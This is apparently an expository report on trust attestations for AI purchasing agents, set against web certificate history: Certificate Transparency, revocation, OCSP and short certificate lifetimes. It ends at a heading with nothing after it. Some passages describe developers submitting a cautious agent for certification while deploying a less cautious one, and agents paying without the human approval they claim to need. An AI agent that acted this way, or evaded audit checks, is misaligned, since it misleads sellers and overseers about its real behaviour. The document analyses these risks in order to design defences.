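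An issuer of agent attestations would need to be able to change algorithms within a few months. Short-lived attestations make this easier if the issuer has a second signing chain ready and relying parties' software accepts the new signatures. The JSON Web Signature format used for Agent Cards offers P-256 as a standard option, so some card issuers may already need to switch. Keys built into hardware are harder to replace. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly replacements, which could include the chips that sign remote attestations.

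The new algorithms may also need replacing eventually. In late 2026, Anthropic published research that it said lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It found no practical consequences for today's systems, and the NSA did not change its recommendations for those standards.

Expiry also doesn't protect attestations kept as records. Suppose a seller keeps the purchasing agent's attestation as evidence that the buyer had promised human approval. If someone breaks the signature scheme two years later, the buyer can claim that the seller forged the attestation afterwards. The seller would then need other proof that it existed at the time of the order.

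### What a forger would gain

A false attestation is easier to exploit than a forged website certificate, which is useful mainly to someone who can divert other people's traffic. The attackers who used DigiNotar's false google.com certificate still had to get between Iranian users and Google. A dishonest company that obtains a false attestation for its own agent can show it to every seller directly. The agent would also pass a check that it holds the matching private key, because the attestation names the agent's own key.

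The company's gain depends on the claim. If the attestation falsely states that a person approves each payment, the seller might reserve stock, skip a confirmation call or admit an agent it would otherwise turn away. The deception could last a long time because the seller can't tell whether a person approved a payment.

A false claim of permission pays off more directly. A fraudster's agent might present a forged attestation that it can order up to €50,000 of parts on credit for a well-known manufacturer. The seller ships the parts, and the manufacturer receives a bill for an order it never placed. This forgery is worth more per use, but it is harder to repeat because the manufacturer is likely to complain when the bill arrives.

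A forger would gain most by claiming both broad permission and close human supervision. Level 4 in Sharif's certificate profile implies both, since it allows large payments with a person's approval. A seller that grants more access to level 4 agents would grant it to the forger's agent too, and would worry less because it would believe a person was approving the payments.

### What an issuer could check

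Web CAs can issue certificates cheaply because software can confirm control of a domain in seconds, without anyone looking at the business behind it. The same kind of check would work for the identity of an agent's owner, but the other claims in an attestation need different evidence.

| Claim | Check an issuer could make | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| This company owns the agent | Confirm control of the company's domain and the agent's key | The company may be dishonest |
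| The owner permits these actions | Confirm them with a responsible person at the company, using contact details from an independent source | The agent may not keep to them |
| The agent asks before each payment | Run trial purchases on a copy of the agent | The company may run a different version |
| The bank rejects payments without an approval code | Ask the bank and attempt payments without a code | The agent may commit the company in other ways, such as by email |

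The last check is the hardest to fool because the evidence comes from the bank, which gains nothing from the attestation. Trial purchases are easier to fool because the applicant supplies the agent being tested. A dishonest developer could submit a cautious agent for an autonomy certificate and sell a less cautious one. An issuer could reduce that risk by tying its signature to the tested software and later making an unannounced purchase through the live agent.

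Under some proposals, the issuer barely checks the applicant's claims about permission. Under Sharif's profile, a platform that listed "approve purchase orders" for an agent without that authority would get a properly issued certificate, and wouldn't need to deceive the CA to get it. The issuer in Hood's draft would notice that the list didn't match the agent's founding document, unless the platform could also write or alter that document.

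More thorough checks can still mislead the reader. For an extended validation certificate, a CA also confirms that a company legally exists. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate. The CA had checked the facts correctly, but most people would associate the name with the payments company. Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying the company name in the address bar in 2019. A seller's claim of "human approval required" could mislead in a similar way, because it might be true of an agent whose approver clicks yes to everything.

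The number of issuers affects the risk from exposed keys. Chrome's program has 43 CA owners, and even one of these specialists generated eight predictable keys. Sharif's APKI design would put a CA in every organisation, so many companies with far less experience would hold signing keys. Each exposed key could do less damage, however, if relying parties accepted a company's CA only for that company's agents. A third-party issuer of autonomy certificates would have fewer keys to protect, but a thief who took one could vouch for any agent.

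Careless signing would be harder to prove for attestations than for web certificates. If a CA issues a certificate for google.com to a stranger, Google can say it never asked for one. But a developer whose agent receives too low an autonomy level has no reason to object, and the issuer can argue that its tests were reasonable or that the disputed payment wasn't "consequential". An issuer that competes for developers' business also has a motive to test lightly, and its signature doesn't show whether it ran 200 trial purchases or none.

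## What can public logs of attestations catch?

A public log can expose an attestation that someone obtained in another party's name, as long as that party reads the log. It is much weaker against an attestation that overstates how restrained an agent is, because the company named in the entry requested the attestation and has no reason to complain.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency (CT) is the web's system of public, append-only logs of certificates. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* introduces it with the DigiNotar break-in. CT puts bad certificates where somebody can notice them. It doesn't directly prevent a certificate authority from signing them, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

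1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-final version, the precertificate, to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. Each log adds the entry to its records, and its operator signs a new summary of the whole log.
5. A browser that receives the certificate looks for the timestamps. Many browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.
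6. Programs called monitors download the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates in their names. Auditors check that the logs kept their promises.

The fifth step makes the system effective because an attacker with a false certificate must either publish it or have most browsers refuse it.

### A tree with four certificates

A log may hold millions of entries, and a reader needs a way to check one of them without downloading the rest. CT uses a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses all the entries into a single hash. Suppose a log holds four certificates, *e*₁ to *e*₄. The log hashes each one and then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, remains:

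*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), and likewise for *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

root = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. The result is a signed tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. For *e*₃ it contains two hashes, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The reader hashes *e*₃ to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines *h*₁₂ with that to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the log contains *e*₃. The proof needs about one hash per level of the tree, so it stays short even for large logs, with about 20 hashes for a million entries and 30 for a billion.

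A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root when the log held three certificates:

old root = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃)

After the fourth entry arrives, the operator sends the monitor *h*₁₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. The monitor uses them to rebuild both the old root and the new one. If the operator had deleted or altered *e*₁ in the meantime, *h*₁₂ would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

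### When readers see different logs

A dishonest operator could carry out a split-view attack by keeping two versions of the tree. The victims see a version whose third entry is a false certificate for a bank, while the bank sees a harmless certificate for someone else in that position. All the proofs work within each version, so neither side notices.

The two versions have different roots, however. If the bank and a victim compared their tree heads for four entries, they would have two conflicting statements signed by the same operator. The operator also has to keep the two groups on separate versions permanently, because no later tree can be consistent with both.

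The defences therefore depend on readers comparing the tree heads they have seen. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft for agents, requires monitors to treat two different tree heads for the same number of entries as evidence of misbehaviour. It also describes witnesses, third parties that countersign a tree head after seeing the log in a consistent state. A reader can then refuse any head that lacks a trusted witness's signature, although witnesses who collude with the operator defeat this check. Requiring timestamps from several independent logs also helps, because an attacker would have to corrupt all of them.

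### Three hijacked country domains

In late September 2026 attackers compromised the country domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed DNS records, which tell software where to find a domain's servers, and could then pass the CAs' checks for domains they did not own. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), they obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains. Google had no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong.

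Google didn't list the domains, but the logs are public. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* used them to reconstruct what Let's Encrypt had issued for Google's names:

| Country domain | Names in the certificates | Issued | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | google.com.gh, youtube.com.gh | September 22 | September 26 |
| .sl | google.sl, google.com.sl, youtube.sl | September 25 | October 1 |
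| .as | google.as, youtube.as | September 27 | October 1 |

After blocking the certificates for its own domains in Chrome, Google searched the logs and found other victims, including several global brands. It also blocked those certificates and contacted the organisations where it could. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* that Google gave no total. The usual figure of 32 certificates comes from the news site iTnews, which compared the logs with Chrome's block list. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* notes that nobody has independently reproduced the count. The iTnews method would also miss any false certificate that Google had missed.

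The logs let one company find other companies' false certificates, which would have been very hard without a public record. Even so, Let's Encrypt's certificates for Google's names stayed valid for four to six days. Google warned that its search might have missed some domains and that Chrome's blocks don't reliably protect people who use other software. It advised domain owners to monitor all their domains, including regional ones they don't use.

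The CAs' own procedures did not flag these certificates as false. Mozilla had faced the same situation after an earlier hijack of Togo's .tg domain. In Mozilla's public bug report *Add attacker-controlled google.tg certificates to OneCRL*, staff changed "misissued" to "attacker-controlled" because the CA had checked who controlled the domain, as the rules require. Only someone who knew what Google had ordered could recognise the entry as false.

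### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA in Croatia issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
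| September 1 | Someone posts about a suspicious certificate on the forum Hacker News |
| September 2 and 3 | Two people report it to Cloudflare, whose staff misjudge both reports |
| September 3 | A report on a public mailing list reaches the right team, and Microsoft blocks the certificates that evening |
| September 4 | Fina revokes the last three certificates |

Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong addresses. It had already revoked nine of them, some within minutes. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

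Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates CT logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to false certificates. It blamed three of its own failures. Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates that name an IP address instead of a domain. Its filters weren't good enough, and its staff couldn't review the huge number of legitimate certificates by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

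The discovery was also partly luck. Most software that connects to DNS services doesn't require a certificate to be logged, and Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software didn't trust Fina by default. An unlogged certificate would still have worked with some software that relied on Microsoft's trust store, and Cloudflare might never have found it.

In *Incident Report*, the mailing-list message that reached Cloudflare, Zhang (2025) identified three certificates that were still valid. Others quickly replied with more suspicious entries from the logs, including a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address registered to Oracle.

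### Logs proposed for agents

Two sets of Internet-Drafts would create similar logs for agents. The table compares them with the web's logs.

| Log | What an entry records | Who runs it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A website's certificate | Several organisations, including Cloudflare | Anyone |
| APKI log, Sharif | A hash of an agent's certificate | Operators independent of the CAs | No rule in the log's specification |
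| AGTP log, Hood | An agent's founding document, and any later suspension, reinstatement, deprecation or revocation | The platform that issued the founding document | Anyone |
| AGTP certificate log, Hood | Identifiers of the agent and its owner, trust tier, type of agent, dates, revocation status | Not specified | Anyone, though the owner may appear under a pseudonym |

Sharif's design is the closest to CT. A CA must log every certificate before delivering it. Relying parties must reject a certificate without a valid timestamp, and should require timestamps from two independent logs for agents in the top two trust tiers. Organisations should watch for certificates they didn't authorise, false claims of affiliation, bulk registrations from unknown CAs, and agents whose trust scores exceed the organisation's policy. The last check comes closest to catching an overgenerous attestation, but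 it relies on each organisation to check its own agents. It is therefore more likely to catch an insider's mistake than to expose a company that wants a flattering score.

The number of log entries could be a serious problem. APKI certificates last one hour by default, and Sharif recommends renewing them halfway through, so each agent would need 48 a day. A company with 1,000 agents would generate 48,000 entries a day. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* says a verifier must download and inspect every entry at least once, even if only a few are relevant. The company would need the kind of filtering that Cloudflare lacked.

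Only the platform that registers an agent may submit entries to Hood's main log, and it signs each one. Hood presents this as a safeguard, because an agent without the platform's key can't rewrite its own history. But Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could register a false agent, refuse valid entries, backdate others or run a split-view attack. The draft leaves the rules for witnesses, which would make some of this harder, to a later version. It is set to expire on November 27, 2026.

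Platforms that use this log don't have to record certificates in it. The separate certificate log in Hood's other draft would record them, but its entries leave out the list of permitted actions. A reader could see that the purchasing agent is in trust tier 1, but not whether it may approve payments. Hood also tells relying parties not to base trust decisions on this log's timestamps yet, so there is no equivalent for agents of the way browsers refuse unlogged certificates.

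Sharif's and Hood's designs both still have an ordering problem to solve. A finished certificate can't contain proof that it has already been logged, because adding the proof changes the certificate's hash. CT solves this with the precertificate. In Sharif's design, the log signs a hash of the certificate, and the CA then adds that signature to the certificate. A relying party would have to remove the signature before comparing hashes, but the log's specification doesn't include that step. In Hood's main log, an entry must contain the agent's permanent identifier, but the platform can compute that identifier only after it receives the log's receipt for the entry.

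### Who would recognise a bad entry?

A log is useful only if someone can tell when an entry is false. Google's *The Claimant Model*, a guide to designing such systems, identifies who could verify each claim. In its example, a phone maker logs its software updates. The maker's security team can check an update's hash and version number, but a security company has to check the update for malware.

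The same question gives different answers for different parts of an attestation:

| Claim in the log | Who could recognise it as false |
|---|---|
| The agent belongs to this company | The company |
| The company lets the agent order on credit | The company |
| The bank rejects payments without an approval code | The bank |
| A person approves each payment | The company's staff, or a tester with access to the live agent |
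| The agent operates at level 4 or below | A tester with the same version of the agent |

A log should work well for the first two claims. If a fraudster's agent carried a forged attestation that it could order parts on credit for a well-known manufacturer, the manufacturer could find the entry and object before any bill arrived. It would know which attestations it had approved, just as Google knew which certificates it had ordered.

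The claim about payments is harder for outsiders to check. If the purchasing agent sometimes pays without asking, the people most likely to know work for the company that requested the attestation and benefits from it. A seller sees only its own orders and can't tell who approved them. An outside tester would need a copy of the agent, which the developer may have given only to the issuer.

Some logs avoid this problem by recording claims that anyone can check. One example from transparency.dev is USBArmory, whose log lists the source code, the build tools and a hash of the finished program for each release. Anyone can rebuild the program and compare the hashes. The claim that an agent "asks before paying" can't be checked this way, because even a careful rerun of the trials would only produce another estimate.

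A log could still reveal patterns that single attestations don't show. If an issuer claimed to run 200 trial purchases for each agent but certified 300 agents in a day, others could question its work. A seller that discovered one false attestation could look up every other agent the same issuer had vouched for, much as the mailing list did with Fina. The log would also help a seller that keeps an attestation as evidence. If someone later broke the signature scheme, an inclusion proof and a tree head that others had saved at the time could still show that the attestation existed on the day of the order.

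### Logs of actions

An attestation log records what the issuer signed, so its entries stay accurate even when the agent changes. If the company deletes "ask before paying" from the agent's prompt in May, the April entry is still correct. Checking whether the agent kept to its limit requires a record of what it did.

Zhou proposes a ledger of interactions. Each record lists the sender and receiver, their certificates, the time, and the model version and tools in use. It contains hashes of the input and output instead of their text, as well as a hash of the previous record, so that nobody can alter an old record unnoticed. Both parties sign each record. In a dispute, they hand over the original messages, and an auditor compares them with the hashes. In Zhou's tests, adding a record took about 0.4 milliseconds, and checking a ledger of 100,000 records took 3.5 seconds.

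The ledger should cover exchanges between agents and people as well as between agents. A payment with no approval recorded before it would then be evidence that the purchasing agent broke its rule. However, in Zhou's current version the organisation that deploys the agents may run the ledger, and the design depends on the operator not leaving out or reordering records. A seller would then rely on the buyer to keep a complete record of the buyer's own mistakes. A missing record also breaks the trail for every later step that depended on it. Zhou suggests that several operators agree on each record, or that independent monitors check the ledger as they do in CT.

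Hood also points to a separate proposal that would record what an agent intends to do before any software decides whether to allow it. Fixing this order would make it harder to invent a respectable intention afterwards. Hood's own log records only events that have already happened.

### What publishing gives away

Public logs reveal more than the facts people use them to check. When people searched the logs for Fina's other certificates, they found addresses from private networks and "spoint2013", which looks like the name of an internal server. An APKI certificate could reveal much more, such as the agent's tools and spending limits. A supplier that learned a purchasing agent could spend €10,000 per order would know how high to set its opening price.

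One remedy is to publish less. Hood would let owners use pseudonyms that only authorised parties, such as regulators and auditors, could resolve. This protects individuals but makes it harder for a company to search the log for agents falsely registered in its name. Zhou's ledger publishes hashes, which hide long or unpredictable messages well but not a short reply such as "approved", because anyone can hash the likely answers and compare them with the published hash.

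The variant of Zhou's certificate that lets an agent keep its tools private relies on selective disclosure, which means showing part of a certificate and hiding the rest. It uses BBS+ signatures, with which the issuer signs a list of separate attributes instead of a single text:

(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*_L) → one signature

For each reader, the agent computes a new proof that it holds a valid signature on the whole list. It chooses which attributes to reveal and can prove facts about the others, for example that a permission level is above some minimum. In Zhou's test, the agent revealed 6 of 16 attributes and took about 15 milliseconds to create the proof. If one attribute stated the payment rule, the purchasing agent could show the seller that rule without revealing its tools, model or spending limit.

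Selective disclosure protects the buyer from a curious seller, but it doesn't help an outsider find careless issuers. The outsider would need to see which version the issuer tested, with which tools and under what conditions, and companies have good reason to hide these details from competitors.

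## Why did revoking web certificates work so badly?

Revoking a web certificate protects visitors only if the site's owner reports the problem, the CA publishes the revocation, and each visitor's browser receives the notice and rejects the certificate. But many owners did nothing, and most browsers accepted a certificate when they couldn't check its status. Browser makers now send out their own lists of revoked certificates, and new certificates expire sooner.

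### Revocation lists

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a CA lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. A browser finds the list's address in the website's certificate, downloads the list, checks its signature and date, and looks for the certificate's serial number.

To check one certificate, a browser has to download the entire revocation list that covers it. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, collected 2,800 lists and found that entries averaged 38 bytes. Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate depended on a list of 51 KB, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. A CA can split its revocations among several lists, but GoDaddy used 322 and its average certificate still depended on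 a list larger than 1 MB.

A browser can save a list of revoked certificates and reuse it, but the saved copy won't include revocations made since the download. Shortening the list's validity period requires more downloads, but a long period leaves gaps like the nine-day window in Let's Encrypt's list.

### OCSP and the missing answer

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard since 1999, lets a browser send the CA a single certificate's serial number and get back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually smaller than 1 KB. APNIC points out that "good" means only that the CA hasn't revoked a certificate with that number, not that the CA ever issued one. A false certificate missing from the CA's records, as some of DigiNotar's were, could therefore get a "good" answer.

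The browser had to wait for the CA's answer before it could trust the site. Each query also revealed to the CA which site someone at a particular IP address was visiting. The queries weren't encrypted, so others on the network could read them too (Ristić, 2025, *The Slow Death of OCSP*).

The answers could be out of date because CAs prepared them in advance. Ristić found that several popular CAs issued answers valid for about seven days. A thief who had saved a "good" answer before the revocation could keep using it until it expired.

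Reliability was a bigger problem. Internet Explorer didn't turn OCSP on by default until 2006, and Firefox followed in 2008. By then, according to Ristić, CAs were used to receiving almost no queries, and their servers often struggled with the new traffic. Browser makers didn't want a CA's outage to make websites unreachable, so they let browsers "soft-fail", or accept the certificate if no answer arrives.

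Soft-failing defeats the check against an attacker who controls the visitor's network:

1. A thief copies a shop's private key. The shop finds out, and the CA revokes the certificate.
2. The thief, who controls a Wi-Fi network, diverts a shopper's connection to a fake copy of the shop. The fake site presents the shop's real certificate and can prove that it holds the matching key.
3. The certificate's signature and dates are in order, so the shopper's browser sends the CA an OCSP query.
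4. The query has to cross the thief's network, and the thief blocks it.
5. The browser receives no answer and loads the fake site.

Someone with a stolen key can impersonate a site only if they can divert its visitors, and an attacker who controls the visitors' network can also block the revocation query. The check can still help if the attacker diverts visitors another way, such as by changing the site's DNS records, because the query may then reach the CA. Adam Langley of Google, quoted by APNIC, considered such cases too rare to justify slowing down every connection.

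The alternative is to "hard-fail" and reject any certificate whose status is unknown. That would stop the thief in step 5, but a CA's outage would then block every site it had certified, which would make its OCSP servers an attractive target. Hard-failing also causes trouble on hotel and airport Wi-Fi, where visitors can't reach the CA until they log in. Liu and colleagues still favored it, arguing that angry customers would push CAs to run better servers and that existing ways of distributing web content could spread the load.

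### Stapling

OCSP stapling moves the query from the browser to the website. The site's server regularly fetches a signed answer about its own certificate and sends it with the certificate at the start of each connection. The browser doesn't have to wait for the CA, and the CA doesn't learn who is visiting.

The thief's fake site can leave the answer out. Many honest sites don't staple either, so the browser can't treat a missing answer as a sign of an attack. Must-Staple, a 2015 addition to the certificate format, was meant to fix this by marking a certificate as acceptable only with a fresh stapled answer. The thief would then be unable to use the certificate after the last "good" answer expired.

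Firefox supported Must-Staple, but Chrome and Safari didn't. Ristić suspects that one reason was poor stapling in popular web servers such as Apache and Nginx. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* also cites the servers' handling of stapling, which created serious risks of downtime. The web-security writer Helme adds that site owners disliked making their site's availability depend on an OCSP server they didn't control.

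Even ordinary stapling was rare in March 2015, when only about 3% of certificates came exclusively from servers that stapled, according to Liu and colleagues. Their scan connected to each server once, so it missed some servers that staple only after fetching an answer, but repeated connections suggested that this changed the result by less than a fifth.

### What site owners did after Heartbleed

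In April 2014, a bug called Heartbleed gave researchers a rare chance to see how certificate owners respond when they should revoke. The bug was in OpenSSL, encryption software used by many web servers, and it let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these reads, so owners had to assume their keys had been stolen. They needed to install the corrected software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

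In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked the certificates of the million most popular domains through roughly weekly scans of the internet. They also connected to the servers to work out which had run software vulnerable to Heartbleed. In a test on servers known to have been vulnerable, this method identified 98% of them.

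A study of the Heartbleed bug found 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced 27% of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. They had not revoked 60% of the certificates they replaced because of Heartbleed, so a thief with the old key could still have impersonated the site. About 4% of the replacements reused the old key, which made replacing the certificate pointless.

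When Zhang and colleagues downloaded the CAs' revocation lists, 95% were less than a day old, so the CAs' publishing schedules weren't to blame. Revocations dropped every weekend, which suggests that revoking a certificate required someone at the website or the CA to act. A fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked had at least two years left before they expired, so Zhang and colleagues recommended shorter lifetimes.

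Some certificates could not be revoked in any useful way because they listed no address for either a CRL or an OCSP server. Netcraft, an internet security company, found a three-year certificate of this kind on an affected Italian site. Liu and colleagues later counted 4,384 of them among about five million certificates.

### What browsers checked in 2015

Liu and colleagues then studied the whole revocation process, from the owner's request to the browser's response. They used 74 internet scans from October 2013 to March 2015 and downloaded the CAs' revocation lists daily for six months. More than 8% of unexpired certificates had been revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed, up from just over 1% before Heartbleed.

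To test browsers, the researchers created a root certificate, installed it as trusted, and used it to build 244 test cases. Some certificates were revoked, and for others the CRL or OCSP server didn't respond. The researchers tried 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table shows how the main combinations treated an ordinary website's own certificate.

| Browser | Method used to check for revocation | If no answer came |
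|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | None, except for extended validation certificates | Accepted |
| Firefox 40 | OCSP only | Accepted |
| Safari 6 to 8 | CRL or OCSP | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 11 | CRL or OCSP | Rejected |
| Mobile browsers tested on iOS, Android and Windows Phone | None | Accepted |

No browser handled every case correctly, and Internet Explorer, which did best, still treated an "unknown" answer as acceptable. The Android browsers requested stapled answers and then ignored them, even when the answer was "revoked". Browsers rarely checked for revocation and website owners rarely revoked certificates, so each side could argue that doing its part was pointless.

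These results are for browsers from 2015. APNIC reported in 2026 that Safari and Firefox rejected a revoked certificate in its OCSP tests, while Chrome accepted it.

### Lists that browser makers send out

Chrome stopped making routine OCSP queries in 2012. Instead, Google gathers the CAs' lists, selects some of the revocations and sends them to every copy of Chrome as a CRLSet. The browser checks the CRLSet on the user's device, so the check causes no delay and reveals nothing to the CA. An attacker on a café's Wi-Fi can't remove an entry that Chrome has already received.

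The main weakness of CRLSets was coverage. Google limited the file to 250 KB and left out CRLs with too many entries. In the 2015 study, CRLSets contained 41,105 of about 11.5 million revocations, or roughly one in 280. Coverage was better for the thousand most popular websites, at 41 of 392 revocations. More than 90% of the revocations that Google did include appeared within two days.

Mozilla sends Firefox a revocation list called OneCRL, which concentrates on intermediate certificates. It had only eight entries in 2015, but a short list of this kind can prevent a lot of harm because an intermediate's key can sign certificates for any website.

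Liu and colleagues suggested fitting more revocations into the same space with a Bloom filter, a row of *m* bits that all start at 0. For each revoked certificate, *k* hash functions choose *k* positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. The browser later calculates the positions for the certificate it is checking. If any of those bits is 0, the certificate isn't among the revoked ones. If all of them are 1, it probably is, although other certificates may have set the same bits by coincidence. With *n* revoked certificates in the filter, the chance of such a false alarm is approximately:

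(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

A 250 KB file has 2 million bits. It could hold 200,000 revocations, eight times as many as the fullest CRLSet in the study. With seven hash functions, the formula gives a false alarm rate of about 0.8% for valid certificates. After an alarm, the browser would check the CA's own list, so few visitors to honest sites would have to wait.

Mozilla's CRLite extends this idea to cover the larger CAs in full. According to APNIC, it reduced 6.7 GB of certificate data to a 1.3 MB filter. Helme considers CRLite a real solution for desktop computers and powerful phones but doubts it suits most other devices.

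### The end of OCSP

In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of CAs and browser makers that sets rules for web certificates, voted to make OCSP optional and CRLs mandatory. Microsoft changed its rules to match in October 2024, which left CAs free to drop OCSP. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates in May 2025 and turned off its OCSP servers on August 6, 2025, once the last certificates with those addresses had expired.

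Let's Encrypt shut down OCSP, its service for checking whether a certificate had been revoked, mainly to protect privacy. It didn't keep records of who visited which site, but Aas warned in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that a CA could keep them by accident or a government could force it to collect them. The service was also expensive to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Servers donated by Akamai handled most of these, but 15,000 a second still reached Let's Encrypt's own servers.

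CRLs therefore outlasted the protocol designed to replace them. The main browser makers now process the lists centrally, so each user no longer has to download them all. Ristić thinks these systems should at least cover intermediate certificates but questions whether they could cope with a mass revocation.

### Shorter lifetimes

A browser can enforce expiry by comparing the certificate's end date with the clock, without a revocation list or a query. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) adopted a schedule that cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five CAs voted for it, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, while five CAs abstained and none opposed it. Supporters argued that revocation depends on too many parties acting correctly, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. They also pointed out that a certificate describes the facts on the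 day it is issued and becomes less trustworthy as those facts change.

*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates of the intermediate steps. Each limit applies only to certificates issued on or after its start date, so a 398-day certificate issued in early March 2026 can remain valid until April 2027.

Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, or six days and 16 hours, according to its *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. Since March 15, 2026, the Forum's rules have counted certificates as short-lived if they last no more than seven days, and CAs don't have to provide revocation for them. Let's Encrypt's staff said in the thread *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"* that they wanted a margin below the limit. They had once issued 90-day certificates that lasted a second too long.

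The benefit is easiest to see when a thief has a certificate's key and browsers ignore revocation. If *L* is the certificate's lifetime and *a* its age at the time of the theft:

exposure = *L* − *a*

A theft on the first day makes *a* almost zero, so the thief can use the certificate for almost its whole lifetime. If the theft is equally likely at any time, the average exposure is half the lifetime.

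| Lifetime | Status | Exposure after theft on the first day | Average exposure | Certificates needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Limit before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 1 |
| 200 days | Limit from March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 2 |
| 100 days | Limit from March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 4 |
| 47 days | Limit from March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | 8 |
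| 160 hours | Available as an option | Just under 7 days | About 3 days | 55 |

Working revocation would shorten the longer exposures. Let *n* be the time until the owner notices the theft and the CA revokes the certificate, and *r* the time until browsers find out:

exposure = min(*L* − *a*, *n* + *r*)

If *n* is ten days and *r* is nine, revocation cuts the exposure from 398 days to 19 for the longest-lived certificate and from 47 to 19 for a 47-day one. It makes no difference for a six-day certificate, which will already have expired.

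These figures hold only if the owner uses a new key at each renewal. If the owner keeps the old key, a thief who has stolen it can use it with the new certificate, which is public. In the months that Zhang and colleagues studied, up to 53% of replacement certificates kept the old key. Even if the owner changes the key, a thief who still has access to the server can steal the new one.

APNIC is skeptical that 45 days is much safer than 90, because attackers can do their damage within hours. DigiNotar's false google.com certificate supports that doubt, since it went unrevoked for 50 days and a 47-day limit would have ended it only three days earlier. But a six-day certificate issued the same day would have expired before the interception in August. Short lifetimes are therefore more useful against prolonged spying than against a quick theft.

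### The cost of constant renewal

A site owner can realistically renew a certificate by hand once a year, but not 55 times. By March 2029, the rules will also let a CA reuse a check of domain control for only ten days, down from 398. Owners will need software that proves control and requests and installs certificates automatically, and someone to monitor it for failures.

The Taiwanese CA TWCA abstained from the vote because it considered cutting certificate lifetimes from 100 days to 47 too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's concern that sites unable to automate renewal might give up HTTPS. Browsers show a milder warning for a site without encryption than for one with an expired certificate, so an owner struggling with renewals might choose the less secure option.

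Short lifetimes also make a site depend on its CA staying online. If a site renews a 160-hour certificate halfway through its life, the CA can be down for a little over three days before visitors see errors. A 47-day certificate renewed with a third of its life left allows about 16 days. Both tolerate longer outages than hard-fail OCSP, under which an outage of a few hours could block visitors whose browsers had no saved response. But if renewal fails on the site's side over a long weekend, a 160-hour certificate may expire before anyone returns to work.

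Let's Encrypt has no plans to make six-day certificates the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. The article says owners who have fully automated renewal should be able to switch to them.

### Failure, or a method for the wrong setting?

One reading of this history is that revocation failed and expiry replaced it. Langley proposed years ago that certificates should last a few days and that a CA could "revoke" one by refusing to renew it. Ristić calls short-lived certificates a plausible answer to revocation "even if it doesn't actually involve any revocation". The Heartbleed figures support this view, because most owners didn't act even in a well-publicised emergency, and a certificate expires whether or not its owner acts.

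A second reading is that revocation works when one party controls the software that enforces it. Google can send a block to every copy of Chrome, and Mozilla blocked eMudhra's intermediate certificates in Firefox within three hours of hearing about them. Neither company had to wait for website owners, and the blocks held even if a revocation query went unanswered. Ristić expects that OCSP could still work on private networks where the same organisation runs both ends of the connection and can require a fresh response.

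The evidence supports the first reading for ordinary website certificates and the second for a small number of dangerous ones. Intermediate certificates still need revocation, since they usually last for years and their owners can't replace them every week. Even the supporters of shorter lifetimes at the CA/Browser Forum described revocation as a complement to expiry.

### Linux and other software outside the browser

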